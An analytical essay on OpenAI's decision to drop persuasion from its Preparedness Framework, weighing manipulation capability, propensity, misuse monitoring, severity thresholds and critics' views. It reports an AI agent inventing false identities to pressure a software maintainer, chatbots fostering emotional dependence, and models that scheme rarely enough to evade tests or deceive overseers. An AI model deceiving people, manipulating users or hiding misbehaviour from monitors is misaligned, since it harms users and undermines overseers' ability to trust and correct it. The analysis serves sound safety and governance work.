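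Researchers can test whether a model complies with such a rule. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, with a developer's own model also acting as the judge. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the result is weak evidence about its current models. OpenAI now has its own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes.

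The Model Spec also covers what a model does when nobody has asked it to manipulate anyone, so this argument does address propensity. Three of its rules matter most here:

- A model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Model Spec. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is short of money asks about paying for ChatGPT, and a model that urges her to upgrade breaks the rule.
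- A model working on a task may not deceive people unless its instructions explicitly authorise it.
- A model should avoid language that could isolate a user or make her emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this rule to October 2025 and place it at the highest level of authority, so a company that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model can't switch it off.

The lonely goodnight message would break the rule on emotional reliance, and inventing false identities to press a software maintainer would break the rule on deception. The hall-booking chatbot is a harder case because a petition helps the user get her booking, so pressing for one is arguably not a separate goal. Inventing a deadline would be deception, but using guilt alone would not. The chatbot does conflict with OpenAI's broader principle that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's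 summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these rules or this principle, and OpenAI made human agency a core value in the October 2026 version.

For unprompted manipulation, OpenAI can fairly say that it has a better tool than a capability threshold, because training can change how a model behaves, which a threshold can't do. But the rules don't set a limit that would delay a release if a model exceeded it. They also don't reduce the model's capability, so if someone stole a model that follows all of them and trained the rules away, it would be just as persuasive.

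### Catching campaigns after release

OpenAI's investigators find influence operations and ban the accounts behind them. The 2026 version of the argument adds the claim that this kind of monitoring is preferable to testing a model before release.

A comment in OpenAI's Model Spec helps to explain why. It says spam and scams are hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the content afterwards. The same polite letter opposing the new road might go to one neighbour or, under false names, to 10,000 households. An investigator who sees one account producing thousands of these letters has evidence that no test of the model could have provided. The argument is sound for misuse, and the small audiences of most campaigns caught in 2026 give it some support.

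This argument doesn't apply to manipulative propensity. When a chatbot makes a user feel guilty, the manipulation is in the reply, so a tester can find it before release. Monitoring could also find it afterwards, but only if OpenAI searched for manipulative replies as well as suspicious accounts.

Developers also can't monitor how people use open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They can't recall these models either, so only tests run before release can affect the decision to release them.

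A safeguard alone is also not a reason to stop tracking a risk. OpenAI monitors its service for hackers and for people seeking biological weapons, yet it still tracks both risks. Once a model reaches High in either category, the company must show that its safeguards work before releasing the model. If it relies on monitoring, it has to argue that it can stop malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. One kind of evidence the framework suggests is how many accounts testers posing as attackers can create without being detected. OpenAI relies on the same kind of monitoring for persuasion, but the framework doesn't require it to show that the monitoring works.

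OpenAI could reply that such evidence is expensive and worth demanding only where a failure could kill thousands of people. That may be right, but the case for monitoring then depends on the separate argument about severity.

### Leaving it to society

OpenAI's two examples of a societal remedy both concern records of where content came from (provenance). The company sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that develops a standard for such records, and has supported provenance bills in Florida and California.

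Provenance marks help with one part of misuse, passing off machine-made pictures and videos as real. They help less with text, because a post loses its mark when someone copies it into another app. A propagandist running his own model can leave the marks out. They do almost nothing about unprompted manipulation, because the user of a companion app already knows she is talking to a machine.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But he argues that, even with advance warning, no such response could deal with a model at OpenAI's old Critical level, which could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. No published experiment has found a model close to that level, but this doesn't answer his view that a developer should track a risk long before it becomes serious.

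The societal argument also gives OpenAI a reason to keep measuring capability and to publish the results, even if no release decision depends on them. If platforms and electoral authorities have to prepare for more persuasive models, they need to know how persuasive the models are, and the developer is best placed to find out first.

In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear risks from the tracked categories to the research categories but included persuasion in neither. For the nuclear change, it pointed to physical and legal barriers outside its control, such as restricted access to fissile material.

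### The severity bar

OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) so that the worst risks get the attention they need. It also says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Of the reasons OpenAI gave in April 2025, the high bar is the only one that concerns the framework's purpose and the only one that could apply to capability, propensity and misuse alike. The others describe what OpenAI does instead.

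No influence operation that OpenAI or Anthropic reported in 2026 appears to have come close to the bar. Fraud would not easily reach it either, because a model would have to help cheat 100 million people out of $2,000 each to cause $200 billion in losses.

However, the definition covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses. A campaign that changed the result of an election without violence would qualify only through its economic effects. Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 definition of extreme risks also includes comparable damage to the social and political order. Someone who accepts that definition can agree with OpenAI about every fact and still think persuasion belongs in the framework. This disagreement is about which harms should count, so more experiments won't settle it.

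Unprompted manipulation could reach the 2025 definition's threshold gradually, because the definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If 500 million people use a chatbot, and its tendency to encourage dependence contributes to death or grave injury for one user in 100,000, that is 5,000 people. The best reply is that harm which builds up slowly gives the developer time to notice it and retrain the model, though this assumes that someone is looking for it.

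A single deception could also do enormous damage if an agent used it to get into a power company's control system. OpenAI would treat this as a cyberattack and count the social engineering under Long-range Autonomy. That seems sensible if the people who test the agent's hacking also test how well it deceives people.

OpenAI's 2026 governance document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, using a lower bar. The EU Code requires signatories to assess that risk, so the listing is not an admission that OpenAI set the wrong bar in 2025.

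### Difficulty of testing

The researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than biological weapons or hacking. Persuasion can help as well as harm. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and a model could use the same ability to spread them. But this is also true of the categories OpenAI tracks. The company itself says that cybersecurity skills help defenders as well as attackers.

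The difficulty of testing varies across the three questions:

- For capability, the argument has weakened since April 2025, because large experiments have now measured effects on opinions, signatures and donations. Ethics still rules out tests with high stakes and the deliberate manipulation of vulnerable people.
- For propensity, testers can measure a rate in any situation they can stage, though a model may recognise the test.
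- For uplift, the argument remains strong, because a campaign's reach depends on platforms and on rival models as well as on the model under test.

Even when an ability is hard to test, OpenAI's own rules provide an alternative to removal. Its research categories include abilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". Long-range Autonomy is a research category because OpenAI considers its threat models too immature for a tracked category. If the main problem with persuasion had been that it was hard to measure, the natural step would have been to make it a research category too.

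### The five criteria as a grid

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Failing one criterion was therefore enough to justify removing persuasion, but OpenAI did not say which one it failed. Outsiders need to know because the answer determines what evidence would bring persuasion back. If persuasion failed on severity, someone would have to show how it could cause much greater harm, whereas a better test could be enough if it failed on measurability.

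In the grid below, "OpenAI" marks the cells based on something the company wrote. Every other cell is an inference from the evidence, and OpenAI has not endorsed it.

| Criterion | Capability | Propensity | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: frontier AI opens a causal path to severe harm | Yes, for a model that could convince almost anyone | Yes, if an agent deceives someone who guards an important system | Yes, though no known campaign has gone far along the path |
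| Measurable: capability tests closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, since tests use low stakes | Not as worded, because a rate of manipulation is not a capability | OpenAI (2026): monitoring after release suits influence operations better |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI (2025): no | Seldom in one case; possible through many small harms | OpenAI (2025): no |
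| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Probably, as few people could afford a champion debater for every voter | Yes, in that the model itself is a new actor | Often on cost, less often for states with large staffs |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Depends on what people do before the effect fades | Yes for a fraudulent transfer, no for slowly growing dependence | Mixed, since people can correct a rumour but can't easily rerun an election |

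OpenAI's claim about severity covered persuasion as a whole. The grid lists it under capability and misuse because the old levels measured capability and OpenAI justified them mainly by citing misuse.

OpenAI's case is strongest on severity and weakest on the "net new" criterion, which is effectively a test of uplift and counts lower cost as well as greater scale. For example, the operator in Bangladesh who filled a publishing schedule alone with Claude would probably have needed a staff in 2021.

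OpenAI asks the five questions about capabilities, so a propensity to manipulate can't become a tracked category by itself, however common it is. The lack of such a category is therefore not evidence about how often OpenAI's models manipulate people.

Mowshowitz thinks the last criterion is the only technical ground for excluding persuasion. He objects that persuasion may be impossible to undo, because the people a model has persuaded will not want to undo it. In the follow-up surveys, most of the effect on opinions faded within months, which is evidence against his objection for current models. But people may sign, pay or vote before the effect fades. Mowshowitz is also describing a far more persuasive model that stays in contact with the people it has convinced, and nobody has data on that.

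### What each safeguard covers

The alternatives to a threshold also differ in which risk they reduce.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Misuse, by lowering compliance | Harmless-looking requests, and manipulation nobody asked for |
| Account monitoring | Misuse on the developer's own service | Downloaded or stolen models, and operators who avoid detection |
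| Provenance marks | Misuse that depends on hiding where content came from | Copied text, and content from tools that add no marks |
| Alignment training | Propensity | Situations that differ from those in training |
| Protection of model weights | Misuse by thieves, who could remove the other safeguards | Anything the model does for ordinary users, and all open-weight models |

None of these makes a model less able to persuade people. OpenAI says reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, which is true as long as the safeguards work.

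Evidence that alignment training has worked is the hardest to get. The AI policy analyst Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that testing a model's behaviour can't provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming. A scheming model could act so rarely that it never does so during a test. This matters a great deal for deceiving one engineer in charge of an important system, which needs to happen only once to do damage, and less for guilt-tripping, which does its damage by being common.

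### Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz

Stein-Perlman thought the removal was right, but Mowshowitz thought it was a serious mistake and was unhappy that persuasion did not even become a research category.

Their reasons differ less than their conclusions. Stein-Perlman was not very worried about models changing people's views, which he took to be OpenAI's focus, but he remained somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive. He did not say who would use that ability, though much of his criticism of the new framework concerns misaligned models that work against their developers.

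Mowshowitz mainly fears a model so persuasive that it could convince the people talking to it of almost anything, including that it is not dangerously persuasive. It might convince other AI systems too. This worry is about extreme capability, and again not about political campaigns. It is most frightening if the model uses the capability for its own ends.

So Stein-Perlman mostly approved of removing a category about shifting opinions, while Mowshowitz mostly objected to losing a warning about models that nobody could resist. Someone could consistently agree with both, and favor dropping the op-ed comparisons while adding a test of how well a model can deceive its overseers. OpenAI's Undermining Safeguards category is a step towards such a test, though Stein-Perlman complains that it seems unconnected to the safeguards OpenAI proposes against misaligned models.

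Mowshowitz and OpenAI disagree about whether general persuasive ability deserves tracking. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's concerns about persuasion are "mundane and reversible", and that the threat will not stay that way. "Mundane" is a fair description of the influence operations reported in 2026, and many of them were probably reversible. That supports OpenAI's judgement about present misuse, but it neither confirms nor refutes Mowshowitz's prediction about much more capable models.

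### Arguments for keeping the category

Critics of the removal also sometimes use evidence about one risk to argue for a remedy for another. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that downgrading "deception" was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. His premise is about capability, and later experiments have supported it. But greater persuasive power doesn't show that models deceive people more often. It is a reason to set a capability threshold, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether deception was increasing.

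Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, said that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. The danger to children is a reason to test how models treat vulnerable users, which the old category did not require. The category's levels described effects on typical readers and whole countries, so a model could have harmed many children without reaching High. The danger in authoritarian states comes mainly from misuse by governments, some of which can run their own models.

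Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were approaching them, a concern that fits the old category better. If OpenAI had kept its levels, it would now have to decide whether models that out-argue champion debaters are still Medium or have reached High. Removing the category made the company less accountable, though this doesn't show that OpenAI removed it to avoid that decision.

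Removing the persuasion category may have been a smaller loss than it seems. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored its 2023 plan to test copies of its models fine-tuned for misuse. If he is right, the old persuasion scores probably understated what a determined propagandist could get from a model, and restoring the category without better elicitation would bring back the same weakness.

Fear of election propaganda is the most common reason for wanting persuasion back. It justifies monitoring, and studies of how much a small team can publish and how many people it can reach with a model's help. It also partly supports a capability threshold, since more convincing messages would help a propaganda campaign. It does not support a test of unprompted manipulation, because a model that never manipulates anyone unprompted could still write 10,000 false articles on request.

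The Mythos 5 agent that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer gives developers a reason to test how agents treat people who obstruct them. The incident does little to support bringing back OpenAI's 2023 levels, because those levels didn't account for how often a model manipulates.
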